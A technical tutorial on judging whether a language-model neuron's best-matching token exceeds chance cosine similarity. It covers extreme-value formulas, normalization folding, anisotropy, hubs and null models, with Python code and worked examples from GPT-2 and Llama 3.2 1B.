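The unknown t appears on both sides, but the right side depends on it only weakly. Replacing t there with the rough value √(1−N^(−1/k)) gives a formula that can be evaluated directly. This is the corrected formula in the table, and it is the median of the limit in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics*. The Gumbel formula keeps an approximate version of the factor A·t but replaces (1−t²)^k with the normal tail e^(−dt²/2). The packing formula in the table, √(1−N^(−2/(d−1))), drops A·t·ln 2 but keeps (1−t²)^k. The common shortcut √(2 ln N/d) drops A·t·ln 2 and also uses the normal tail.

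All entries are medians for random vectors. The second-to-last row uses 64 dimensions, the width of one attention head in GPT-2 small.

| Search | Exact | Corrected | Gumbel | Packing | √(2 ln N/d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 768, one against 50,257, absolute | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.157 | 0.167 | 0.168 |
| d = 768, one against 50,257, signed | 0.151 | 0.150 | 0.151 | 0.167 | 0.168 |
| d = 768, all pairs of 50,257, absolute | 0.221 | 0.221 | 0.224 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
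| d = 128, one against 8,192, signed | 0.325 | 0.324 | 0.331 | 0.364 | 0.375 |
| d = 64, one against 50,257, absolute | 0.511 | 0.510 | 0.543 | 0.539 | 0.582 |
| d = 10, one against 1,000, absolute | 0.860 | 0.860 | 1.071 | 0.886 | 1.175 |

The shortcut is too high mainly because it drops the factor A·t. At GPT-2 small's median this factor is about 5.4, so the shortcut overestimates the probability of large cosines more than fivefold. The remaining error comes from using the normal tail, which is heavier than the true one because a normal variable has no upper limit. This error is negligible at 768 dimensions but large at 64. The shortcut is further off in a signed search because it doesn't account for losing half the candidates.

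Adding candidates barely reduces the shortcut's error, because the ln ln N term it omits from the Gumbel formula shrinks very slowly relative to 2 ln N. With 1.26 billion pairs, the shortcut is still almost 6% too high.

The shortcut's estimate is too high, but using it as a cautious threshold does not give a fixed false-positive rate. In GPT-2 small, about 13% of random directions have a best match in absolute value above the estimate of 0.168, so it is too lenient for a 5% test. In the signed search with 128 dimensions, a size used in work on sparse autoencoders, about 5% exceed the shortcut's estimate.

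For a quick estimate by hand, the packing formula, √(1−N^(−2/(d−1))), is the better of the two rough formulas. The difference is small at the widths of language models, but it matters once ln N is no longer tiny compared with d. With 1,000 candidates in 10 dimensions, the shortcut and the Gumbel formula both return cosines above 1, while the packing formula is only 3% too high. The packing formula also has a theoretical guarantee that, however the candidates are arranged, the probability that a random direction has a best match above this value tends to zero as N and d grow. The convergence is slow, and for independent random candidates at GPT-2 small's size, the probability is still about 15%.

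Reported thresholds and p-values should come from the exact calculation rather than from any of these formulas. It works in every regime, and it is practical where simulation is not, such as for a search over ten billion candidates. The formulas are more useful for checking a result or seeing how a threshold changes with d and N.

### Arranged vectors can stay further apart

The chance level for all pairs describes vectors that ignore one another. Vectors that someone has deliberately spread out can have a much smaller largest cosine. The Welch bound, published by Lloyd Welch in 1974, limits how small it can be. For n unit vectors in d dimensions, with n larger than d, the largest absolute cosine is at least

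√((n−d) / (d(n−1))).

The proof uses the matrix of all n² cosines, including each vector's cosine of 1 with itself. Its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most d of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when those d are equal, so it is at least n²/d. This sum equals the sum of all the squared cosines. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and dividing by the n(n−1) remaining entries therefore gives a lower bound on the average squared cosine between different vectors. The largest squared cosine is at least the average, so the same bound applies to it.

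For 50,257 vectors in 768 dimensions, the bound is 0.0358, just below the root-mean-square cosine of random vectors, 1/√d = 0.0361. Rearranging this many vectors can therefore barely reduce their typical cosine, but it can remove the rare large cosines.

Luisto tried to do this numerically by starting with random vectors and repeatedly nudging them apart, along with two methods based on random sampling. Luisto considered the expected maximum for random vectors hard to derive and estimated it by simulation, but the all-pairs law gives its typical size directly. For 8,000 vectors and absolute cosines:

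| Dimensions | Welch bound | Luisto's best arrangement | Median maximum for random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.088 | 0.246 | 0.468 |
| 768 | 0.034 | 0.082 | 0.200 |

No pair in Luisto's arrangement of 8,000 vectors at 768 dimensions has an absolute cosine above 0.082, whereas about 720,000 of the 32 million pairs would exceed that value if the vectors were random. The smallest achievable maximum absolute cosine lies somewhere between the Welch bound, which real arrangements may be unable to reach, and Luisto's value.

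Training could have a similar effect, because vectors with large cosines interfere with one another when a model uses them together. A largest cosine below the chance level would then be evidence of learned structure, just as one above it would be. Guha argues that trained vectors pack more tightly than random-projection bounds suggest. That comparison does not settle whether their largest cosine is below the chance level, because these bounds guarantee far fewer nearly orthogonal vectors than random sampling typically produces. Luisto calculated that a direct application of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the standard bound, guarantees only 13 vectors in 768 dimensions with cosines within about 1/3 of zero. By the all-pairs law, a set of about 26 billion random vectors would have an even chance of meeting the same condition.

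Guha's measure of spread, the mean plus two standard deviations of the pairwise cosines, also describes ordinary pairs rather than the closest one. Among token vectors, however, Guha found a long tail of high cosines between related tokens such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats".

The arrangement of the tokens can raise the typical best match of a random direction only slightly. If the direction is uniform and independent of the tokens, the probability of a match above t is at most N·P(t), however the tokens are arranged. For GPT-2 small, this bound is one half at t = 0.159, so no arrangement of its 50,257 tokens can raise the median absolute best match above 0.159. The median for random tokens is 0.156. Clustering can lower the median considerably, because tokens that point in nearly the same direction add few new chances of a match.

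## Testing one weight vector against a whole vocabulary

A chance threshold applies to cosines, but most tools for matching neurons with tokens report dot products, often from weights that leave out part of the model. The weights therefore need preparation before anyone can compare a score with a threshold. For example, the scores in a published exploration of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, look like cosines and fall in the same range as the chance thresholds, but they are neither normalized nor signed.

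### The procedure

1. Extract the neuron's write vector and the unembedding vector of every token. Leave out vocabulary entries that the model never met in training.
2. Multiply each unembedding vector, coordinate by coordinate, by the learned scale of the model's final normalization layer. If that layer is a LayerNorm, also subtract from every vector the mean of its own coordinates.
3. Divide every vector by its length, so that dot products become cosines.
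4. Decide whether a token pointing the opposite way counts as a match. Make this choice before looking at the results.
5. Count the comparisons. One neuron chosen in advance gives N = V, and a search over many neurons gives V times the number of neurons.
6. Compute the chance threshold for that d and N.
7. Report the token, the signed cosine, N, and the adjusted p-value, which is the probability that the best of N random cosines would be at least as large.

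The function below does this for an absolute search.

```python
from math import expm1, log1p, sqrt
from numpy.linalg import norm
from scipy.stats import t

def vocabulary_test(v, E, scale, layernorm, neurons=1):
    # v: write vector (d,)  E: unembedding (V, d)  scale: final norm (d,)
    E = E * scale
    if layernorm:                     # False for RMSNorm models
        E = E - E.mean(axis=1, keepdims=True)
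        v = v - v.mean()
    cos = E @ v / (norm(E, axis=1) * norm(v))
    best = abs(cos).argmax()
    c, df = float(cos[best]), len(v) - 1 - int(layernorm)
    p = 2 * t.sf(abs(c) * sqrt(df / (1 - c * c)), df)
    return best, c, -expm1(len(E) * neurons * log1p(-p))
```

Untrained tokens matter more for cosines than for dot products. A token with a very short vector rarely ranks first by dot product, but normalization removes the effect of length, so the token can rank first by cosine even if its direction is noise. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) scores every token in three models by the total size of its coordinates and marks between 2% and 5% of each vocabulary as suspiciously low. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the lowest-scoring tokens were reserved entries that decode to nothing. Removing 5% of that vocabulary lowers the threshold by only about 0.0002, so the reason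 to remove these tokens is to avoid meaningless matches.

### Folding the normalization layer into the weights

A transformer normalizes the residual stream before anything reads it. The version in GPT-2, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the stream's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, and adds a learned constant. *further comments*, a documentation page for the Python library TransformerLens, shows how to move most of this into the neighboring weights. If x is the stream, e a token's unembedding vector, γ the list of learned scales and ⊙ coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, the token's score is

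x·ẽ / σ + a constant, where ẽ = γ⊙e minus the mean of its coordinates.

The constant doesn't depend on x, and σ is a positive number shared by all tokens at a given position. The folded vector ẽ is therefore the direction in the stream that raises the token's score, as long as the neuron's own contribution to σ is small. Comparing a write vector with e instead of ẽ tests it against a slightly different direction.

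Every LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the stream's coordinates, which removes the stream's component along the all-ones vector, so whatever a neuron writes in that direction has no effect. Wang removes this component from the write vectors too. This leaves their dot products with the folded vectors unchanged but shortens the write vectors, which increases the cosines in magnitude. The vectors then have only d − 1 free dimensions, which moves the threshold by about 0.0001 at GPT-2 small's width.

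Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the coordinates without subtracting their mean. The model can therefore use the all-ones direction like any other, and centering would remove information along it. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* tells users to turn off weight centering and bias folding for such models. A separate option in the library, on by default, subtracts the average token vector from every token vector in the unembedding. This changes the cosines but not the model's probabilities, and whether to use it depends on how unevenly the token vectors are spread.

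Many analyses skip folding. Dar and colleagues skipped it, arguing that normalization changes the size of an update but not its direction. This holds for the division by σ, but the learned scales can change the direction because they stretch some coordinates more than others. They also reported that projecting GPT-2's weights without LayerNorm worked well in practice. Their evidence is mostly lists of top tokens, which can stay largely the same under a moderate distortion that would move a borderline cosine across a threshold.

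The cosine also depends on which vector is scaled. Take the write vector v = (1, 2, 2), the token vector e = (2, 1, 2) and the scales γ = (3, 1, 1), without centering. The unfolded cosine is 0.89. Scaling the token vector gives (6, 1, 2) and a cosine of 0.62 with v. Scaling the write vector instead gives (3, 2, 2) and a cosine of 0.97 with e. Both folded versions have the same score, a dot product of 12, but their cosines differ because the vector lengths differ. The scale belongs on the token vector, because the cosine then compares what the neuron writes with the direction in which the stream must move. Folding also makes the unembedding differ from the embedding in models that store one matrix for both, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

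### When a dot product passes for a cosine

A neuron's dot products all scale with the length of its write vector. This doesn't change their order, but it means dot products from different neurons can't be compared.

Token vectors also differ in length, and in some models this determines the result. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Arora described ranking the vocabulary by dot product with each token's own embedding. The top result was nearly always the token itself in GPT-2, but in GPT-Neo, an open model of similar design, it was always the token with the longest vector. Avrahamy and colleagues had a related problem when searching for interpretable directions near a neuron's weights. The search kept moving toward a few poorly trained tokens whose vectors had extreme lengths, so they had to mask those tokens.

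### Twenty neurons in Llama 3.2 1B

*Exploring vocabulary alignment of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B* takes the write vectors in layer 13 of the model's instruction-tuned version and multiplies them by the unembedding matrix. For each of the first 20 neurons, it prints the five tokens with the largest absolute dot products. Five of the neurons are:

| Neuron | Top five tokens | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
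| 0 | "hazi", " unders", " Lak", " OK", "igrants" | 0.080 |
| 6 | " coming", " Coming", "Coming", "coming", " Up" | 0.312 |
| 8 | "es", "ths", "ums", "ues", "oks" | 0.161 |
| 13 | " disconnected", " connection", " connect", "负", " disconnect" | 0.087 |
| 14 | " det", "det", " Det", "Det", " DET" | 0.225 |

The post contrasts neurons such as 6 and 14, which match variants of one word, with neurons such as 0, which match unrelated fragments. It proposes the highest dot product as a measure of how closely a neuron aligns with the vocabulary.

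The base model has a width of d = 2,048, a vocabulary of V = 128,256 and 16 layers of 8,192 neurons each, according to a configuration file on Hugging Face. A second file there lists the same width, number of layers and neurons per layer for the instruction-tuned version. Under the isotropic null, the best-match cosines for these sizes are as follows.

| Search | Comparisons | Median | 95th percentile |
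|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, signed | 128,256 | 0.097 | 0.109 |
| One neuron, absolute | 128,256 | 0.100 | 0.112 |
| 20 neurons, absolute | 2.6 million | 0.113 | 0.124 |
| One whole layer, absolute | 1.05 billion | 0.136 | 0.145 |
| All 16 layers, absolute | 16.8 billion | 0.145 | 0.153 |

The 20 printed scores are not cosines, because the code normalizes neither the write vectors nor the token vectors. It also loads the model with folding turned off. Five of the scores are above 0.124 and the other 15 are below 0.112, but the five higher scores can't yet be counted as discoveries. Using the table requires normalizing both sets of vectors and turning folding on.

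Each score still determines how short the vectors must be for the match to pass. Neuron 6's match, with a score of 0.312, passes the whole-layer threshold if the product of the lengths of its write vector and the " coming" vector is less than about 2.2. Neuron 0's match, with a score of 0.080, passes the single-neuron threshold only if the corresponding product is below 0.72. The configuration file lists a standard deviation of 0.02 for the initial weights, which would make a typical vector 0.02 × √2,048 = 0.91 long and the product 0.82. If training had not changed these lengths, neuron 0's best match would have a cosine of 0.098, almost exactly the chance median, and neuron 6's would have a cosine of 0.38.

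Training changes vector lengths, however, and the printed scores suggest that they differ between neurons. The highest score for neuron 2 is 0.057. At the same lengths, that would be a cosine of 0.07, but a random direction's best match among 128,256 independent candidates is almost always higher. Neuron 2's write vector is therefore probably shorter than the others.

The same problem affects the post's main finding, that the highest scores have a long upper tail, especially in later layers. If all 8,192 neurons in a layer were random, about 90% of their best-match cosines would lie between 0.093 and 0.112, and about 410 would exceed 0.112. A long tail of cosines would be strong evidence of learned alignment, but a long tail of dot products could also come from a minority of neurons with long write vectors.

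Even with proper cosines, whether a match is significant depends on the number of comparisons. Suppose a neuron in this model has a best match with a cosine of 0.13. If the researcher chose the neuron without looking at its cosines, the adjusted p-value is about 0.0004. If the researcher found it by scanning the whole layer, chance alone would produce about 3.7 matches that strong. A researcher who wants to keep many neurons from a scan, and can accept a few false positives, would control the false discovery rate instead.

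Searching by the absolute value of the score suits Llama's gated neurons, but the post also leaves the sign out of its output, so the output doesn't show whether neuron 6's write vector points toward " coming" or away from it. The code should search by absolute value and print the signed score.

### A measure that uses every token

Avrahamy and colleagues compute the kurtosis of a neuron's scores over the whole vocabulary. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the scores after shifting them to mean zero and scaling them to variance one, so the length of the write vector cancels. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A neuron that acts strongly on a few tokens and barely on the rest has a higher value.

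For a random direction and 128,256 random tokens of equal length, the kurtosis would be 3 with a standard deviation of about 0.014. A single token at a cosine of 0.38 would raise it by about 0.7, far more than the noise. One token at the threshold of 0.112 would raise it by only 0.005, less than one standard deviation. Kurtosis is therefore a poor test for one borderline match, but it can detect a group of moderately aligned tokens even if none of them stands out alone.

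Real token vectors vary in length and cluster together, so the value of 3 is not a usable baseline. Avrahamy and colleagues instead compared the kurtosis of "concept vectors", which are neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts, with that of random neurons from the same layers. The median concept vector was at the 90th percentile of the random neurons in Llama 2 7B and at the 95th in OLMo 7B. The groups clearly differ, but one in ten random neurons in Llama still scores higher than the median concept vector. Some difference was also expected, because the concept vectors were already known for coherent vocabulary projections. Better evidence that kurtosis reflects learning comes from another OLMo model, in which it rose sharply early in training.

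### Does a coherent list count as evidence?

The themed lists for neurons 6 and 14 are weaker evidence of learning than they look, because by the informal estimate for GPT-2 Large, perhaps one random vector in five also gives a themed list. Even if every learned neuron produced a themed list, seeing one would raise the odds that a neuron is learned rather than random by only a factor of five. If the same rate held in Llama, a layer of 8,192 random neurons would include more than 1,600 with a partial theme.

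This estimate covers loose themes, such as several verbs in the same form. Four spellings of one word are probably rarer. One can test this by processing random vectors the same way, mixing their lists with the real ones, and having someone rate them without knowing which are which.

A coherent token list also doesn't guarantee strong alignment. Neuron 13's list is mostly about connecting and disconnecting, yet its highest score is 0.087, no higher than those of several neurons with meaningless lists. Its write vector may be short, in which case the cosine could be large, or it may be an ordinary direction that passes near a cluster of related tokens. Computing the cosine can help distinguish these cases, which is impossible from the list alone.

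Avrahamy and colleagues checked top-token lists against neuron behavior. A language model described part of a neuron's weights, then wrote some texts that fit the description and some that didn't. The description passed if the neuron responded more strongly to the texts that fit. Their own method, ROTATE, looks for nearby directions with high kurtosis. In two layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B, its descriptions scored 0.46 and 0.47, against 0.17 and 0.24 for a random baseline. Another method, which repeatedly took the neuron's top tokens, masked them and took the next ones, did no better than chance. That result concerns what activates a neuron, so top tokens may still describe what it outputs.

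### Spelling variants are not separate confirmations

Four of neuron 6's five tokens are versions of "coming", with or without a capital letter or a leading space. How much evidence each variant adds depends on how similar the four token vectors are to one another.

Let the cosine between tokens a and b be c, and suppose a random direction has cosine t with a. The unit vector for b has a component of length c along a and a perpendicular component of length √(1−c²). The direction's cosine with b is then ct from the first component, plus a random amount from the second with mean zero and a standard deviation of about √((1−c²)/d).

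If the cosine c between a and b is 0.8 in Llama 3.2 1B, a random direction whose cosine t with a is 0.112 has an expected cosine with b of 0.090, with a standard deviation of 0.013. About half of the random directions that match a this well will have a cosine of at least 0.090 with b. Among all random directions, only about one in 40,000 has a signed cosine that high with a token named in advance. Treating b as independent confirmation would therefore mistake a result with a probability of about one half for one with a probability of about one in 40,000.

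The scores for neuron 6 fall from 0.312 for " coming" to 0.268, 0.246 and 0.228 for the variants. The match with " coming" alone would predict all three variant scores if the token vectors were equally long and had cosines of 0.86, 0.79 and 0.73 with " coming". Subtracting the component along " coming" from a variant's vector, then taking the neuron's cosine with the remainder, tests whether the variant adds anything to that match. If the match with " coming" explains the variant's score, this cosine will be within the chance range for a single pair.

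The fifth token, " Up", may be more informative than the variants because it is a different word. "Coming up" is a common phrase, so the neuron could be involved in a phrase and not just a word. But words that occur together can also have similar vectors, so " Up" needs the same subtraction before it counts as evidence.

### How similar should the top tokens be to one another?

One way to measure coherence is to average the cosines between the top tokens' vectors. The average expected by chance is slightly above zero, because all of these vectors point partly toward the direction used to find them.

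Let u be the probe, scaled to length one, and let two of the top tokens have cosines t₁ and t₂ with it. Each normalized token vector is the sum of a part along u and a part perpendicular to u. The parts along u contribute t₁t₂ to the cosine between the tokens. Under the isotropic null, the perpendicular parts point in independent random directions and contribute zero on average. If all the top tokens have a cosine of about t with the probe, the expected cosine between any two of them is therefore

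t².

For a random direction in Llama 3.2 1B, t is about 0.1 and t² about 0.01, so the tokens in a random list are nearly perpendicular to one another even though the search selected them for pointing the same way. The average cosine over the 190 pairs in a list of 20 tokens would have a standard deviation of about 0.002. An absolute search requires flipping the sign of token vectors with negative cosines before averaging, or the products for opposite-signed pairs will cancel the others.

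Miyashita's Vocabulary Cluster Score is this kind of average. The method uses singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix to find perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the token vectors' total squared length lies along each. For each of the first 30 directions, it averages the cosines over all pairs of the 20 highest-scoring tokens. Miyashita does not report a chance level, but the formula gives one.

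| Model | Isotropic chance level | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.005 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.007 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.010 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

The chance levels are for random directions. Singular directions are fitted to the vocabulary, but in a vocabulary of random vectors this would raise the chance level by only about a quarter at most. The mean scores are at least 25 times the isotropic chance level. (Some published values disagree: the first direction in GPT-OSS-120B scores 0.30 in the main text and 0.41 in the appendix, and the text gives two directions in Qwen a score of 0.66, above the maximum in its own table.)

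These large ratios show that the token vectors are not isotropic, but not that each direction selects an unusually coherent group. If all tokens share a common direction, any 20 of them will have a positive average cosine. The right comparison is with tokens drawn at random from the same vocabulary, which Miyashita does not report either.

The published figures limit how high the average cosine between random tokens can be. The average dot product between tokens cannot exceed the square of the largest singular value divided by V. Squaring the mean of Miyashita's token scores and dividing by d gives a minimum for the tokens' average squared length. Dividing that maximum by this minimum, and treating the tokens as equally long, gives a ceiling on the average cosine of 0.07 in GPT-OSS-120B, 0.44 in Gemma and 0.22 in Qwen. Gemma's mean score of 0.39 is below its ceiling, so it could be no higher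 than the average cosine between random tokens. GPT-OSS-120B's mean score is twice its ceiling, while Qwen's is only slightly above.

The highest scores are well above the ceilings in all three models, and they belong to recognizable groups of tokens. Gemma's are words spelled as in old printed books, with a long s that looks like an f, and Qwen's are Korean characters. Low scores are harder to interpret. Miyashita treats Qwen's scores below 0.25 as signs of scattered, unrelated tokens, but a score of 0.20 is about 20 times the isotropic chance level and may be ordinary for that vocabulary.

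The tokens Miyashita scores also depend on two arbitrary features of the method. The method ranks tokens by dot product, which favors long vectors, and only then measures their cosines. It also takes only the highest positive scores, although the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary. Reversing the sign would select the tokens at the other end of the ranking and give a different cluster score.

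A high average cosine between a neuron's top tokens is mostly a property of the vocabulary. In Qwen, a random direction would also score high if its nearest tokens happened to be Korean characters. Only the neuron's own cosine with its top tokens, compared with the chance threshold, is evidence of whether training aligned it with them.

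## Choosing the chance model when directions are not evenly spread

The chance thresholds still hold for a random weight vector even though real tokens cluster together, as a short proof shows. The uneven spread causes problems when a trained weight vector leans in the same direction as the vocabulary.

### Clustered tokens do not break the threshold

Let v be a uniformly random direction and let e₁, …, e_V be any fixed token vectors. Only one vector in a pair has to be random, so each token reaches an absolute cosine of t with probability P(t). Let X be the number of tokens that do. Averages add up even when the things counted depend on one another, so the average of X is exactly V·P(t). X is at least 1 whenever any token reaches t, and therefore

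probability that some token reaches t ≤ average of X = V · P(t).

This is the union bound. At GPT-2 small's threshold of 0.175, the right side is 0.051 for both the real vocabulary and a random one. The bound still holds after folding, centering and removing tokens, as long as those choices don't depend on v.

Clustering puts the same average number of hits on fewer directions, so the false-positive rate drops and the threshold becomes slightly too strict.

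The effective number of comparisons measures the slack. It is the number of independent random tokens that would give the same false-positive rate. If the true rate at t is q, the effective number is ln(1−q) / ln(1−P(t)). For two tokens in 768 dimensions, at t = 0.175, it is approximately:

| Cosine between the two tokens | Effective number |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 0.80 | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 1.6 |
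| 0.99 | 1.3 |
| 1.00 | 1 |

Even two tokens with a cosine of 0.8 between them count as almost two separate tokens, because few directions have a high enough cosine with both to pass the threshold. The values in the table change with the threshold, so a vocabulary has no single effective number of tokens.

A direction shared by the whole vocabulary has a larger effect. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) reports that GPT-2 small's unembedding vectors have an average cosine of 0.518 with their own mean. Suppose every token's vector had exactly that cosine with a common direction and were otherwise random. A random direction would then have a match above 0.175 about 3% of the time instead of 5%, and the effective number of tokens would be about 29,000 instead of 50,257. A threshold of 0.171 would bring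 the rate back to 5%.

To get the corresponding figure for a real vocabulary, one can find the best match in it for each of a few thousand random directions, then take the 95th percentile of those cosine similarities. This usually changes the figure only in the third decimal place.

### When the weight vector leans the same way

Training does not draw weight vectors uniformly. Suppose a token vector e and a weight vector v, both of length one, each have a part along a common direction m:

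e = a·m + √(1−a²)·r
v = b·m + √(1−b²)·u

Here r and u are random unit vectors perpendicular to m. The cosine between e and v is

ab + √(1−a²) · √(1−b²) · (r·u).

The first term is the same for every token, while the second varies, as chance cosines do. With a = 0.518, d = 768 and 50,257 tokens, the results are as follows.

| Weight vector's cosine with m (b) | Typical cosine with a token | Expected number of tokens above 0.175 | Median best match, signed |
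|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.0005 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.4 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 460 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 12,700 | 0.28 |

At b = 0.3, a quarter of the vocabulary passes the threshold. The isotropic null gives the best match a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, although no token has any special relation to the neuron. Rejecting the null is correct, because v isn't a uniform draw. But the rejection isn't evidence about the top token, which ranks first only because its remainder happened to raise its cosine the most.

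Even a slight lean toward m can cause many false matches. A weight vector with b = 0.1 looks almost perpendicular to m, but about three in four such vectors would have a false match.

A quick check is to average the weight vector's cosines over the whole vocabulary. For a random direction in the GPT-2 example, this average has a standard deviation of 0.518/√768, or about 0.019. A neuron whose average is 0.05 or more probably leans toward the vocabulary's mean direction, and its best match needs a different baseline.

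### How uneven real vocabularies are

Anisotropy is the uneven spread of vectors over directions. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures it by the average cosine between random pairs of vectors and by the length of the average vector divided by the vectors' average length. Both measures are near 0 when the vectors are evenly spread and near 1 when a single direction dominates.

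For unit vectors, the average cosine over all pairs equals the square of the average cosine with the mean vector, because both depend only on the mean vector's length. Squaring Yamagiwa and colleagues' 0.518 gives 0.268, close to Luisto's average pair cosine of 0.27 for GPT-2. A common direction therefore accounts for essentially all of GPT-2's positive average.

Luisto surveyed the input embeddings of 13 models, most of them from the BERT, T5 and GPT-2 families. The average cosine between two embeddings ranges from 0.02 in RoBERTa-base to 0.53 in DistilBERT. In 12 of the 13 models, at least three quarters of pairs have a positive cosine, compared with the half expected if the vectors were evenly spread.

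Newer models split into two groups. Guha computed the mean plus two standard deviations of the pairwise cosines for 45 models. This value is below 0.1 in 31 of them and above 0.2 in the other 14, whose directions are unevenly spread. Most of those 14 are small, and nearly all use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. One of them is Llama 3.2 1B, which has a value of 0.28, while random vectors of the same width would give 0.04. Small models are also convenient for weight analysis, so the problem is worst in the models people analyze most often.

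How anisotropic a model appears depends on the measure. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times as anisotropic as the next highest of six large models. On Guha's measure, the same model scores 0.23, perhaps four times the value of a typical large model.

The chance baseline also depends on the matrix. In models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, Guha found that a token's two vectors are largely perpendicular and that cosines between pairs of tokens are distributed differently in the two matrices. A baseline measured on input embeddings is therefore a poor guide to the cosines expected by chance between a neuron's write vector and the unembedding vectors.

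These figures all describe tokens. They show that a is large in many models but do not determine b, so an analyst still has to check the neurons.

### Centering, and what it leaves behind

Centering subtracts the average token vector from each token's vector. In the two-part example, this removes the common part completely, so the median best match at b = 0.3 falls from 0.28 to 0.14, well below the threshold.

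Centering the unembedding vectors leaves the model's probabilities unchanged because a component c that every token shares adds the same amount, c·x, to every token's score.

Yamagiwa and colleagues center the vectors before scaling them to length one, because this order preserved the vectors' relation to how readily the model generates each token. The argument about constants also supports centering first. Scaling first shrinks long vectors more than short ones, so the part being subtracted is no longer the same for all tokens.

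The argument does not apply to read vectors, because a neuron that reads the average embedding receives a constant input, which can push it closer to activating or further away. Whether to center the embeddings therefore depends on the question, and it is sensible to report the cosine with and without centering.

Centering also removes only one direction. *Kronecker Embeddings* cites earlier work on word vectors in which the mean and a few other directions mostly encode word frequency. After centering, rare and common tokens may still lie at opposite ends of such a direction, and a neuron that points partly along it will match thousands of them. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), a paper on testing word vectors for bias, cites a related finding that a few coordinates dominate cosines in transformers. The paper proposes whitening, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally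 in every direction.

When the vectors are weights, I would be more hesitant to whiten than to center. Whitening multiplies the token vectors by a matrix, so the weight vector must be multiplied by the inverse to keep the scores unchanged. Whitening also magnifies directions in which the tokens barely vary, and these may contain little but noise. And if a neuron's function is to favor common words, removing the frequency direction removes the alignment we are trying to detect.

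### Hubs

Some tokens are among the nearest neighbors of a very large number of other tokens. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, count how often each vector appears among the ten nearest neighbors of the others. The average count is ten by construction, and they call a vector a hub if its count is 100 or more.

The two-part example shows one way hubs arise. If one token has a cosine of 0.70 with the common direction instead of 0.518, its expected cosine with a neuron at b = 0.3 rises by 0.055, almost two standard deviations of the token-to-token variation. Its expected cosine rises in the same way with every neuron that leans toward the common direction, regardless of what the neuron does.

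Nielsen and colleagues compared unembedding vectors with one another in five models. They found hubs in all five using Euclidean distance, and in all but OLMo after scaling the vectors to length one, which makes distance rank neighbors exactly as cosine does. Most of the top hubs were junk tokens, such as long runs of spaces in Pythia and padding or placeholder tokens in OPT. How often a hub appeared as a neighbor had no relation to how often its token occurs in text.

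But hubs can be meaningful. When the same researchers compared unembedding vectors with the model's final state on real text, as the model does when it predicts a token, the hubs were tokens like "the", "and" and the comma. On one set of texts, Pythia's top prediction was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% when it wasn't. A write vector that matches a common token may be doing something useful, so deleting every hub from the vocabulary could discard useful matches.

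A good first step is to count how many neurons in a layer have each token as their best match. If directions were evenly spread, a given token would be the best match for an average of 0.06 neurons per layer in GPT-2 small, and the chance that any token would be the best match for four or more would be about 3%. If one token is the best match for fifty neurons, either the layer has many neurons devoted to that token or the token is a hub, meaning its vector is close to many directions in general. Comparing each neuron's cosine with that token against the other neurons' cosines with it shows which neurons stand out.

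### What each null model holds fixed

Every null model keeps some features of the weights and randomizes the rest. A significant result is evidence only about what it randomized.

**Isotropic and rotation nulls.** The isotropic null keeps the token vectors fixed and replaces the weight vector with a direction drawn uniformly at random. The rotation null randomly rotates one set of vectors relative to the other, which preserves the cosines within each set. The two nulls are equivalent for a single weight vector, because randomly rotating it gives a uniformly random direction. They differ for a whole layer because only rotation preserves the cosines between neurons, so it gives the right distribution for the number of matches or the best match in the layer.

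Rotating the neurons turns their common direction away from the tokens' common direction, so a shared lean still comes out as significant. One remedy is to rotate only the neurons' components perpendicular to the tokens' mean. At b = 0.3 in the example, this raises the 95th percentile of the best signed match from 0.17 to 0.29, so the match of 0.28 is no longer significant.

Yamagiwa and colleagues' own baseline is closely related to rotation. They compare two attention heads by summing the squared cosines of the angles between the 64-dimensional subspaces that the heads' weights span, which gives a total between 0 and 64. For random subspaces in 768 dimensions, their formula gives a mean of 5.33 and a standard deviation of 0.11. Even the pairing of weight types closest to this baseline had a visibly different spread, and they caution against using the baseline as a significance test. They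 recommend building one from the observed weights instead.

The **Gaussian null with matched covariance** draws artificial neurons from a normal distribution with the real layer's mean and covariance. It preserves the layer's overall tendency to favor some directions, including the common direction, but discards anything specific to individual neurons. The function below returns the best matches under this null, and their 95th percentile is the threshold.

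```python
import numpy as np

def matched_null(E, W, draws=2000, seed=0):
    # E: token vectors (V, d), centered, then scaled to length one
    # W: the layer's weight vectors (n, d), scaled to length one
    rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
    mean, n = W.mean(axis=0), len(W)
    G = mean + rng.standard_normal((draws, n)) @ (W - mean) / np.sqrt(n - 1)
    G /= np.linalg.norm(G, axis=1, keepdims=True)
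    return np.array([abs(E @ g).max() for g in G])
```

Because the covariance also contains learned alignments, this chance baseline can include part of a real pattern. For example, if a hundred neurons all point at one token, the artificial neurons will tend to point there too.

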